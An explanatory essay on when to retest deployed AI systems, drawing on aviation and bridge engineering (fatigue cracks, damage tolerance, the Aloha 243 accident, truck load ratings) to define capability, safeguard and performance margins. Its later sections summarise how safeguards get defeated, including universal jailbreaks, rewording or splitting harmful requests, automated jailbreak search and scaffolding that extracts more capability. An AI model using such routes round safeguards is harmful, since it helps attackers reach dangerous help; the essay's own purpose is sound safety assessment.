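# When to retest deployed AI systems: safety margins, tolerance thresholds and test intervals

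## What a safety margin is, for a bridge and for an AI system

A safety margin is the distance between the measured state of a system and the point at which its risk becomes unacceptable. Engineers have long built such margins into bridges, ropes and aircraft, and AI developers now rely on them too. They test what a model (the trained program behind a chatbot, for instance) can do and how it behaves, and they release it if the results are far enough from what they consider dangerous. Those results describe the system on the day of the test. Afterwards, people put it to new uses and attackers learn ways around its protections, so the margin can shrink even if the model stays the same. When to test again depends on what the margin consists of, which is easiest to see in engineering.

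### Strength divided by load

The factor of safety is the strength of a part divided by the load on it. In *Factors of safety* (2025), Dr. Drang, an engineer who blogs under that name, gives the example of a one-inch-thick wire rope that breaks at about 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000 pounds. Its factor of safety is 103,400 / 20,000 = 5.17. The margin of safety is the factor of safety minus one, here 4.17. This means the rope could carry an additional 4.17 times its present load before breaking.

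Not everyone computes the margin that way. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), the formula already contains the factor that the rules demand:

margin = strength / (load × required factor) − 1

The load here is the "limit load", the largest that engineers expect the part to carry in service. If the rope were required to have a safety factor of 5, its margin by this formula would be 103,400 / 100,000 − 1, or about 0.03. So the same rope has a margin of 4.17 or 0.03, depending on whether zero means that it is about to break or that it only just meets the rule. This ambiguity also arises with AI systems, where zero nearly always means that the system only just meets the rule. In some fields the margin is a plain difference, with no division. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

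People pay for a rope five times as strong as they need because both the load and the rope's strength are uncertain. Some loads are much more uncertain than others. An engineer can work out the weight of a full water tank quite closely from its volume, but an office floor may one day hold a crowd, or paper stacked to the ceiling. Dr. Drang explains that American structural engineers therefore typically multiply the changeable load on a floor by 1.6 and the weight of the building itself by only 1.2. Strength is uncertain because steel varies from batch to batch, the mathematical model simplifies the real part, and ropes and bridges gather damage in use, which is why people inspect them.

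The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) treats load and strength as probability distributions on the same axis. If f(x) is the probability density of the load and G(x) is the probability that the strength is below x, the probability of failure is the integral of f(x)·G(x) over all x. It is small when the two distributions barely overlap, and a larger factor of safety moves them further apart. Engineers often don't know the strength distribution. For nuclear fuel pins and reactor containments, they normally replace it with a single cautious limit and estimate the probability that the load exceeds it. Limits for AI systems are mostly of this kind, but with much less evidence behind them.

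A safety margin also protects against failures that nobody has anticipated. The Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed because engineers did not understand what wind could do to it, and the Liberty ships of the Second World War cracked because engineers did not understand how their steel could fail. No probability estimate had included either failure. Hansson also names human error and faulty theory as dangers, and points out that a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is wrong. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. Of the reasons for keeping a margin, this one probably applies most strongly to AI.

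A good original design does not guarantee that a safety margin will remain adequate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began its work on safety margins because it was concerned that operators were raising the power of old reactors, extending their lives and burning fuel for longer. Each change could satisfy every regulation, but together the changes could reduce the margin, possibly by more than the sum of their separate effects.

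### Three margins in an AI system

A loaded beam can bend permanently, buckle sideways or tear at its bolts, and engineers calculate a separate factor of safety for each. An AI system also needs a separate margin for each way it can fail. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already commit to including a safety margin when they judge a model's risk, but the term as used there covers at least three distances, which don't change together.

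The *capability margin* is how far a model is from an ability that would make severe harm possible, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Google DeepMind (2024) uses the term "Critical Capability Levels" for the lowest levels of ability at which a model could contribute to such harm. In the bridge comparison, the model's ability is the load, and the strength is whatever outside the model currently prevents the harm, such as scarce expertise, secure computer networks and watchful suppliers.

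Dividing the danger threshold by a model's score does not give a useful safety factor, because ability has no natural unit. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking skill and experts think danger begins at 80. The ratio is 2, but it doesn't show how close the model is to danger, because the second 40 points might take years or a single further round of training. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its sample policy for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, lists cyber and biology tests but warns that scores on them do not map clearly onto a capacity for real-world harm.

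The load, here the AI system's abilities, is also hard to measure. Testers see only the abilities they manage to bring out by prompting the model, giving it tools or training it further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that capability tests can show when a model reaches a threshold only if this effort, known as elicitation, is sufficient. The paper also predicts that the thresholds will change as society adapts to more capable AI, so they may change while a system is in use.

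Developers could in principle estimate risk directly, as the probability and severity of harm. Complete models of that kind are extremely difficult to build, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and developers commonly use capability as a proxy instead. This tends to leave the risk limit itself without a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework describes unacceptable scenarios but does not state a maximum risk in terms of probability and severity.

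The *safeguard margin* compares the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards (the strength) with the effort attackers are willing to make (the load). Safeguards are measures that limit harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who has access. Both strength and load can be measured in hours or money, so this seems to be the AI margin most like a rope's. If skilled testers need 50 hours to break the safeguards and the attackers who matter give up after 10, the safety factor is 5.

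The figure of 50 is based on the easiest attack those testers found, and somebody else may find an easier one. METR lists two candidates: rewording a harmful request so that it looks innocent, and splitting it into harmless pieces, perhaps giving the pieces to different models. Once one person publishes a method that works, others need only the time it takes to copy it. Unlike the weight on a bridge, attackers also look for the weakest point. Both margins are therefore easy to overestimate, because weak elicitation makes the load look lighter than it is and unimaginative attacks make the protection look stronger than it is.

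For some image-recognition systems, researchers can prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size will fool the system. That size is a true safety margin, a distance in the engineer's sense. But the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes these proofs as covering only narrow classes of attack and failing to scale to large networks. Developers have to rely on testing for everything else.

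The *performance margin* is how far a system's error rate lies below the rate its operator will tolerate. The observed rate corresponds to the load on a rope, and the tolerated rate to the rope's strength. Both are percentages, so dividing the tolerated rate by the observed rate gives a safety factor, which is 2 for a system that errs half as often as its operator allows. This factor differs from a rope's because the operator chooses the tolerated rate, while a rope's breaking point doesn't depend on anyone's decision. A rope also breaks when it reaches its limit, but the first error past the tolerated rate does no more damage than the one before it.

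The observed rate depends on both the system and its inputs. Drawing on their experience with critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that safety makes sense only for a mechanism in a particular environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers usually show that a system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The National Academies consider the specification itself incomplete, because examples define what a learned component should do and nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

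### An assistant with a 1% error rate

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a general-purpose assistant and tests it with a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or poisons. The assistant answers 10 of them and refuses the rest, so its harmful-answer rate is 1%. The company decided beforehand that the highest rate it would accept is 2%.

That limit is the *tolerance*, a value set in advance that a measured quantity may not pass. Setting it in advance matters because a company that first measures 2.3% will be tempted to decide that 2.5% is acceptable. The assistant's factor of safety is 2 / 1 = 2. Its margin as a plain difference is one percentage point, which is easier to track over time. As in NASA's formula, a margin of zero would mean that the assistant only just meets the rule.

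Even the 1% is an estimate. If the 1,000 requests are a fair sample of all requests of that kind, 10 harmful answers are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. One harmful answer in 100 requests would also give 1%, but it would not rule out a true rate of 5%. The figure measures only the performance margin. An assistant without the knowledge to help a poisoner and one with expert knowledge of toxins could both score 1%, despite having very different capability margins. The figure also doesn't measure how the assistant would respond to someone who kept trying for a week.

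The company would be unwise to wait for 2%, so it sets an *alert threshold* at 1.5% to leave time to act before reaching the tolerance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* uses the same term for the point in its "early warning evaluations" that flags when a model's capabilities are nearing a critical level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set of "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both sets for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

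*Retesting*, or re-evaluating, a system already in use means repeating some or all of its safety assessment. For the assistant, the smallest retest sends the same 1,000 requests again. A fuller one would add new requests, a serious attempt to break the safeguards and fresh elicitation. These additions matter because an unchanged assistant will score much the same on the same requests, even if its users now send very different ones.

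A *trigger* is a date, measurement or event that requires someone to retest. The company might choose the end of each quarter, a spot-check result above 1.5%, and the day it connects the assistant to a web browser. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* set "trigger points" for light testing, based on measures such as time, computing power or user access. METR suggests reassessing when new patterns of use emerge that earlier assessments did not account for.

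The *test interval* is the time, or the amount of change, that the company allows between scheduled tests. The assistant's test interval is three months. During a model's development, it may make more sense to base the interval on the amount of change. METR offers the option of a new assessment each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms.

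If the assistant's rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, the test at month six would show 1.6%, which is above the alert threshold. The company would then have four months before the rate reached 2%. But the rate could rise much faster. One widely shared trick for getting round the refusals could use up the whole one-point margin in an afternoon, between two tests.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have to write down the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. To do that honestly, the invented company would need to work out what could make its one-point margin shrink, how it would find out, and whether to retest, restrict or withdraw the assistant if the rate passed 2%.

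## How structures lose strength and how their inspections are timed

Aircraft and bridge engineers face much the same questions as the invented company, and worked out many of their answers after accidents. Fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, is a major cause of lost strength in metal. *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (2026) attributes up to 90% of structural failures to fatigue. Fatigue cracks grow at a roughly predictable rate, so engineers can calculate how often to look for them. But a structure can also lose margin without cracking if the load on it grows.

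### How a crack grows

The skin of an aircraft cabin stretches slightly on every flight because the air pressure is higher inside than outside, and a bridge beam bends whenever a truck crosses. The loads can be much too small to deform the metal permanently. Roylance (2001) points out in *Fatigue* that a single load of this size does no harm, so an ordinary strength calculation can make an unsafe part look safe.

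A crack usually starts at something that concentrates stress, such as a rivet hole, corrosion pit, scratch or manufacturing flaw. Each load deforms the metal at the crack's tip and lengthens the crack slightly. A longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip, so it grows faster. Eventually the remaining metal can't carry the next heavy load, and the part breaks suddenly.

The Paris law describes the long middle stage, when growth is steady:

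da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack (or half its length, if it lies in the middle of a plate) and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. Δσ is the highest stress in a cycle minus the lowest, and Y depends on the shape of the part and of the crack. Y, Δσ and a together give ΔK, the range of the "stress intensity factor", which measures how severe the stress is around the crack tip. C and m are constants that engineers find by growing cracks in samples of the material. According to Wang's *Fatigue Crack Growth and Life Prediction* (1996), m is between 2 and 4 for many engineering materials. *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics* (2025) calls the law phenomenological because it summarises measurements rather than deriving the growth from the physics of metals.

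Suppose that C is 1 × 10⁻¹¹ (for growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), m is 3, Y is 1 and Δσ is 100 MPa. Inspectors can find a crack once it is 2 mm long, and the part breaks when the crack reaches 20 mm. At 2 mm, ΔK is 7.9 MPa√m and the crack grows by about 5 nanometres per cycle. At 20 mm it grows about 32 times as fast. To get the number of cycles in between, engineers integrate the law over the length of the crack. With m = 3 and lengths in metres, this gives:

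N = 2 / (C·Y³·Δσ³·π^1.5) × (1/√0.002 − 1/√0.02) ≈ 35,900 × 15.3 ≈ 550,000 cycles

An inspection every 550,000 cycles would give inspectors only one chance to find the crack, possibly just before the part broke. Wang's rule sets the interval at half the calculated life, about 275,000 cycles here. No matter when the crack passes 2 mm, two inspections will then fall due before it reaches 20 mm, so inspectors who miss it the first time get a second chance.

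The protection a second inspection adds depends on why the first one missed the crack. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) reports that the US Air Force bases its inspections on a 90% probability of detection. If misses were independent, two such inspections would both miss a crack only 1% of the time. But if a bracket hid the crack from the first inspector, it will probably hide it from the second as well.

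The crack also stays short for most of its life. After 275,000 cycles it is only 4.6 mm long, and it grows the other 15 mm in the second half of its life. Finding cracks early therefore gives much more time than building a part that survives longer ones. If the part could survive a 40 mm crack, its life of 550,000 cycles would increase by only 14%. If inspectors could find only cracks longer than about 6 mm, fewer than 210,000 cycles would be left after a crack became detectable. A US Air Force design handbook published on the AFGROW website gives a similar figure, a quarter of an inch (6.4 mm), as the flaw size to assume at a fastener hole after an inspection with the fasteners still in place.

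Heavier loads shorten the time to failure in two ways. With m = 3, a 26% increase in Δσ doubles the crack's growth rate, which halves the number of cycles it takes to reach a given length. The part also breaks at a shorter crack length. In one of Wang's examples, a plate under a peak stress of 200 MPa breaks when its crack measures 28.7 mm from centre to tip. At 250 MPa the same formula gives about 18 mm.

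Real loads vary from cycle to cycle, and their order affects how fast a crack grows. One heavy pull can slow a crack for a while because it leaves compressed metal ahead of the tip. The Air Force saw this in two fatigue tests of the KC-135 tanker aircraft. In 1962 its engineers applied 90% of the limit load every 200 flights, and in 1972 they applied only 62%, which was closer to real use. Lincoln reports 367 cracks from the harsher test and 1,060 from the gentler one. The wing in the 1962 test lasted 55,080 hours, yet aircraft in service had 14 cases of unstable cracking between 1,800 and 5,000 hours. So testing with heavier loads than normal use is not necessarily cautious.

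### From safe lives to damage tolerance

The Air Force at first designed its aircraft for strength alone. Its B-47 bomber was meant to fly high, but in late 1957 crews began flying it extensively at low altitude, where turbulence and a strenuous bombing manoeuvre put different loads on the wings. AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF* recounts that two B-47s broke up in flight on 13 March 1958, and that three more were lost during the investigation.

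The Air Force responded by giving each type of aircraft a "safe life". Engineers load a test airframe repeatedly until it fails, then divide the hours it lasted by a scatter factor, usually four. A fighter intended for 4,000 hours of flying therefore has to survive 16,000 hours in the laboratory. The scatter factor allows for ordinary variation between airframes, but not for an aircraft with a serious defect that the test airframe didn't have.

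The F-111, a combat aircraft with wings that swing backwards in flight, passed such a test. A wing structure reached 16,000 simulated hours, and because the test loads were harsher than those expected in service, the Air Force took this as proof of a 6,000-hour safe life. On 22 December 1969 an F-111 with about 100 hours of flying lost its left wing, and both crew members died. Investigators traced the failure to a manufacturing flaw in a steel wing fitting. The factory's inspection methods included magnetic particles, ultrasound and X-rays, but they missed the crack because of the fitting's shape and the crack's angle and tightness. Covering this aircraft would have required a scatter factor of about 160, which would have reduced the safe life of every other F-111 to 100 hours.

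Before returning the fleet to full use, the Air Force cooled each aircraft to −40 °C and loaded its wings to the design limit. Steel is more brittle when cold, so a shorter crack can break it. An aircraft that survived therefore had no crack that long, and engineers could calculate how much time any smaller crack would take to become dangerous at normal temperatures. By 2000 the cold tests had produced 11 major failures, which suggests that the 1969 flaw was not an isolated case. Lincoln concludes that each of those aircraft would have failed in service sooner than the fatigue tests had indicated.

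The Air Force then adopted *damage tolerance*, the practice of assuming that cracks exist from the start and inspecting often enough to find them before they are dangerous. It wrote the approach into its standards in 1972 and added detailed requirements in 1974. According to Lincoln, the guideline for newer military aircraft is that a crack that starts at 1.27 mm must take two service lifetimes to become critical.

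Civil aviation followed in 1978, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added damage tolerance to section 25.571 of its rules for large aircraft. That section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, requires manufacturers to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) explains how to comply. Manufacturers work out when damage first becomes detectable and when it would leave the structure too weak, then plan inspections between those two points. They can still use safe lives where damage tolerance is impractical, as it may be for landing gear.

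### What the inspections of Aloha 243 missed

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot length of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The rush of air swept a flight attendant overboard. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people on board survived.

Cabin skin fatigues mainly with the number of flights, because each flight pressurises it once, but Aloha scheduled heavy maintenance by flight hours. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident, the airline planned this maintenance every 15,000 hours, while Boeing recommended every 20,000. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each, and Aloha was accumulating flights about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. Aloha's interval was therefore about 50% longer than Boeing's when counted in flights. The FAA had approved the programme without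 giving enough weight to this difference.

Aloha also split the heavy check, which normally takes an aircraft out of service for weeks, into 52 work packages. Mechanics did parts of it overnight, knowing the aircraft had to fly in the morning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, considered this an inappropriate way to judge an aircraft's overall condition.

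Aloha's aircraft failed at stringer 10 on the left, a joint that the FAA had not ordered airlines to inspect. Boeing had published inspection instructions for a series of joints along the fuselage, but in 1987 the FAA required airlines to inspect only the two at stringer 4, one on each side. An FAA employee later testified that those joints were statistically more likely to crack and that the agency had also considered the amount of work involved. Other aircraft had already developed cracks at stringer 10 on the right-hand side.

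Even the compulsory inspection missed some cracks. Aloha had inspected and repaired one of the stringer 4 joints, but investigators saw cracks there after the accident. They concluded that the required test, which uses electric currents to reveal cracks in metal, could have found them at the time of the inspection. The airline's records were too poor to show whether mechanics had done the test badly or not at all. Aloha's president disputed that the test could have found the cracks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* quotes him as citing "substantial evidence" that they were not detectable. Whoever was right, a shorter interval would have added little protection at that joint, because repeating an inspection only helps if it can find the damage.

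The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the maintenance programme's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause of the accident. The investigators also found that staff had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal. A passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

Engineers also wrongly expected reinforcing straps to stop any long crack, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. They thought such damage would be obvious, so they left the thin skin out of a special inspection programme for older 737s. On the Aloha aircraft, small cracks at many neighbouring rivets joined into one long crack. A Paris-law calculation for a single crack would not predict how suddenly this can happen.

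The FAA calls the advanced stage of this process widespread fatigue damage. Its 2011 guidance rules out relying on inspections alone to prevent it, because the cracks are at first too small for normal methods to find reliably. The agency's earlier rule (Federal Register, 1998) aimed to ensure that such cracking would not occur during an aircraft's intended service life, and manufacturers now have to support their case with fatigue tests of full-scale structures. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) extended the effort to certain existing aircraft, whose manufacturers had to establish a "limit of validity", the number of flights or hours up to which the evidence supports the maintenance programme. No airline may fly an aircraft beyond this limit unless the manufacturer or another applicant justifies an extension, usually with more fatigue testing.

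The limit of validity brought back something like the old safe life, now used together with inspections. A new type of aircraft may enter service before its fatigue test is finished, but until then no aircraft of that type may make more than half the number of flights simulated so far on the test airframe.

### Bridges and heavier trucks

American inspectors check bridges mainly at fixed intervals. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE, 2026) gives the current default intervals as 24 months for routine inspections and 60 months for underwater ones. The 24-month default also applies to close-up inspections of steel members in tension whose failure could bring the bridge down.

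The Federal Highway Administration's current rules (Federal Register, 2022) allow longer and shorter inspection intervals depending on risk. A bridge that meets specific criteria can go up to 48 months between routine inspections, and a fuller risk assessment can also justify changing the interval. The rules allow inspections to be up to three months late.

States can withdraw a bridge's longer inspection interval. Under the Nebraska Department of Transportation (NDOT)'s *Inspection Intervals supplement* (2026), bridges that no longer qualify for a 48-month interval return to 24 months. If the change makes an inspection overdue, inspectors have three months to carry it out. In March 2026 the state also suspended the 48-month interval for some bridges whose condition had not necessarily changed. NDOT's *Notification of Extended Bridge Inspection Interval Suspension* (2026) explains that the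 department wanted most of its bridges inspected under a new federal data standard.

Engineers inspect a bridge to establish its condition and separately calculate its *load rating*, the weight it can safely carry. As of July 2026, *Inspection procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to rate a new bridge within three months of its initial inspection. They must rate it again when a relevant change comes to light in the bridge's condition, its own weight or the traffic on it. If legal trucks are too heavy for the bridge, the owner has 30 days to put up weight-limit signs. A bridge that can carry less than three tons of traffic must close.

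Many bridges get weight limits because they have worn. In March 2026 Pennsylvania set a 20-ton limit on a bridge in Westmoreland County after a routine inspection found deterioration in its substructure, as WPXI's *New weight limit placed on Westmoreland County bridge after inspection uncovered deterioration* reports. Other bridges get a limit because trucks have changed. Manufacturers now build short trucks with many axles to haul waste or construction materials, and these trucks concentrate a heavy load on a small part of a bridge. They overstress some bridges in ways engineers didn't account for, because their earlier calculations assumed longer vehicles. The Choteau Acantha's *Load limit reduced* reports that Montana had to recalculate the ratings of 4,500 bridges for this reason, and that the state limited single-unit trucks with six or seven axles to 31 tons on one of them.

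An inspector looking for rust and cracks would not have found this loss of margin. Software doesn't rust or crack, so this is also the kind of loss to expect there. Missouri's transport department (MoDOT) made a similar change in June 2026 to two bridges built in 1968. MoDOT's *Updated Weight Restriction Placed on U.S. Route 65 bridges* announces a limit of 40 tons for single-unit vehicles, down from 60. It attributes the change to an updated load analysis and mentions no new damage.

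Legislators can also reduce a bridge's safety margin by allowing heavier trucks. From January 2027, Iowa will issue permits for milk trucks weighing up to 136,000 pounds, compared with 96,000 now, according to Land Line's *How heavy is too heavy?*. If a bridge can hold three times the weight of a 96,000-pound truck, its factor of safety would fall from 3 to about 2.1 when the first 136,000-pound truck crossed, even though the steel had not changed. The real loss depends on how many axles the new trucks have and how far apart they are, because a longer truck spreads its weight over more of the bridge.

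The Paris law suggests that heavier trucks would cause more fatigue damage overall, even though, as their supporters argue, they need fewer trips to move the same goods. If stress rose in proportion to the truck's weight and the exponent m were 3, each crossing would extend an existing crack 2.8 times as far. Moving the same total weight would take 29% fewer crossings, so the crack would still grow about twice as fast. Bridge owners would have reason to shorten the inspection interval as well as recalculate the permitted load.

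They can do so only if they know the traffic has changed. The US Air Force's training command once dramatically changed how it used its T-38 jet trainers without telling the maintenance engineers. The engineers left the inspection intervals unchanged, and a structural failure followed. Lincoln lists it among the important structural failures in the Air Force's history.

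## What shrinks the margin of a deployed AI system

The maintenance engineers of the T-38 missed a change in how pilots flew it, and the company with the hypothetical assistant could miss more. Users may start asking for different things, attackers may find ways around the assistant's refusals, and outsiders may build software that gets more out of the same model. None of this alters the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. The company may also change the weights in an update, or connect the assistant to email accounts and payment systems it could not reach before.

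In October 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, listed changes after a model's release that call for new tests. They included new tools such as web search, permission for customers to train the model further, and outsiders' discovery of ways to bring out its abilities or get round its safeguards. Researchers have since measured the effects of most of these changes, some far better than others.

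### Users who ask for different things

*Distribution shift* is a change in the inputs a system receives from those it was trained or tested on. It reduces the performance margin without changing the weights.

Suppose nine in ten harmful requests to the assistant are of familiar kinds, and it answers 0.5% of them. The rest are in a language it handles badly, and it answers 5.5% of those. Its overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. If the company starts selling the assistant abroad and the share of harmful requests in that language grows to three in ten, the overall rate rises to 2%, which is the tolerance. Testing with the company's fixed set of 1,000 requests would still give 1%.

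Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how forecasting models age. They paired each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices with four standard types of model, which made 128 pairs. They trained each model on one year of data up to a random date, measured its error in a later period, and divided that by its error at the time of training. They repeated this for thousands of combinations of dates. Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the pairs.

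Vela and colleagues deliberately chose data without abrupt changes and only models that predicted well at first. Even so, some models failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then began to deteriorate, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Other models stayed accurate for years even though the data drifted. They conclude that drift in the data can't by itself explain or predict a model's decline.

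The 91% includes every pair that got worse by any amount, so it doesn't show how many became unfit for use. The models were also small and predicted a single number, so the result is no basis for expecting the same share of chatbots to decline. Few chatbots stay unchanged for long enough to find out, because developers replace them so often.

Inputs can also differ because a system has moved to a new place. The Epic Sepsis Model is hospital software that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% reported by the developer and the 50% expected from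 guessing. At the alert level examined in the study, the software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between the developer's results and Michigan's, so the gap does not isolate the effect of different inputs. Even so, a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have overestimated its safety margin.

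### Attackers who learn

The safeguard margin shrinks as attackers learn, even if the model's weights stay the same. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tried.

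AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, so the safeguard margin had grown from one system to the next. AISI credits extra layers of protection, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known weaknesses. Developers can add some of these protections to a model already in use, so the margin of a single system can grow as well.

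The two times also differ because the expert used a publicly known weakness against the first system but spent seven hours finding a new one in the second. In the earlier example, where attackers give up after 10 hours, a published method that takes half an hour to copy would cut the safety factor from 5 to 0.05 until the developer fixed the weakness.

Strong protection in one area is weak evidence of strong protection in others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can't fix a weakness in copies that other people already have, but they could leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked for open-weight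 protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training.

More capable models are not automatically better protected. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI thinks the work developers put into safeguards matters much more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. An attacker who can choose between models will presumably choose the cheapest to break, so one developer's wide safety margin does not protect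 the public if another developer's margin is narrow.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older model, so the share that gets past the model's own refusals has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol still held out against FAR.AI despite its lower refusal rate, probably because OpenAI also runs separate programs that screen for abuse.

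In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one will become a poor measure of how strong a safeguard is.

### More ability from the same weights

Testers measure a model's abilities with the tools and methods available at the time. When these tools and methods improve, the same model can do more, and its capability margin shrinks.

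In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for such gains. If a model trained with an amount of computing power C performs better once it has a web browser, they estimate the amount C′ needed to train a model that performs as well without one. The ratio C′/C is the *compute-equivalent gain*. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was at least that large. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computing power of its original training.

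"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It expressed each technique's gain as the multiple of training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If a developer follows METR's option of retesting at each doubling of effective compute, a fivefold gain equals about 2.3 test intervals, and a customer could achieve it without any further training by the developer.

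That comparison overstates the danger somewhat, because more training improves a model at nearly everything, while a calculator helps only with sums. Davidson and colleagues also took their numbers from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. They suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

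AISI has since measured some of these gains directly. A *scaffold* is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI isn't sure why. In a separate experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, which raised success on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text the old one needed, so attackers could get the same result for much less money.

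How much work testers let a model do matters even more for some tasks. They usually limit this work in *tokens*, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

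Success rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the model would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens. If experts considered a 20% success rate dangerous, a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would still report a comfortable margin.

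AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. For one other recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so a test with a fixed limit misses more of a model's capability with each generation.

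More tokens don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help when a model can check its own results, for instance by running the code it has written. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that some tasks benefit from using the tokens on one long attempt and others from different arrangements, so a large limit alone may not show everything a model can do.

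Whether the margin shrank in these cases is debatable. If $10 was enough to reveal an ability, the model probably had it on the day of release, and the first test overestimated the margin. The margin does shrink after release when scaffolds improve or tokens become cheaper. In both situations, a later test of unchanged weights gives a more worrying result, so they look much the same to a company deciding whether to retest.

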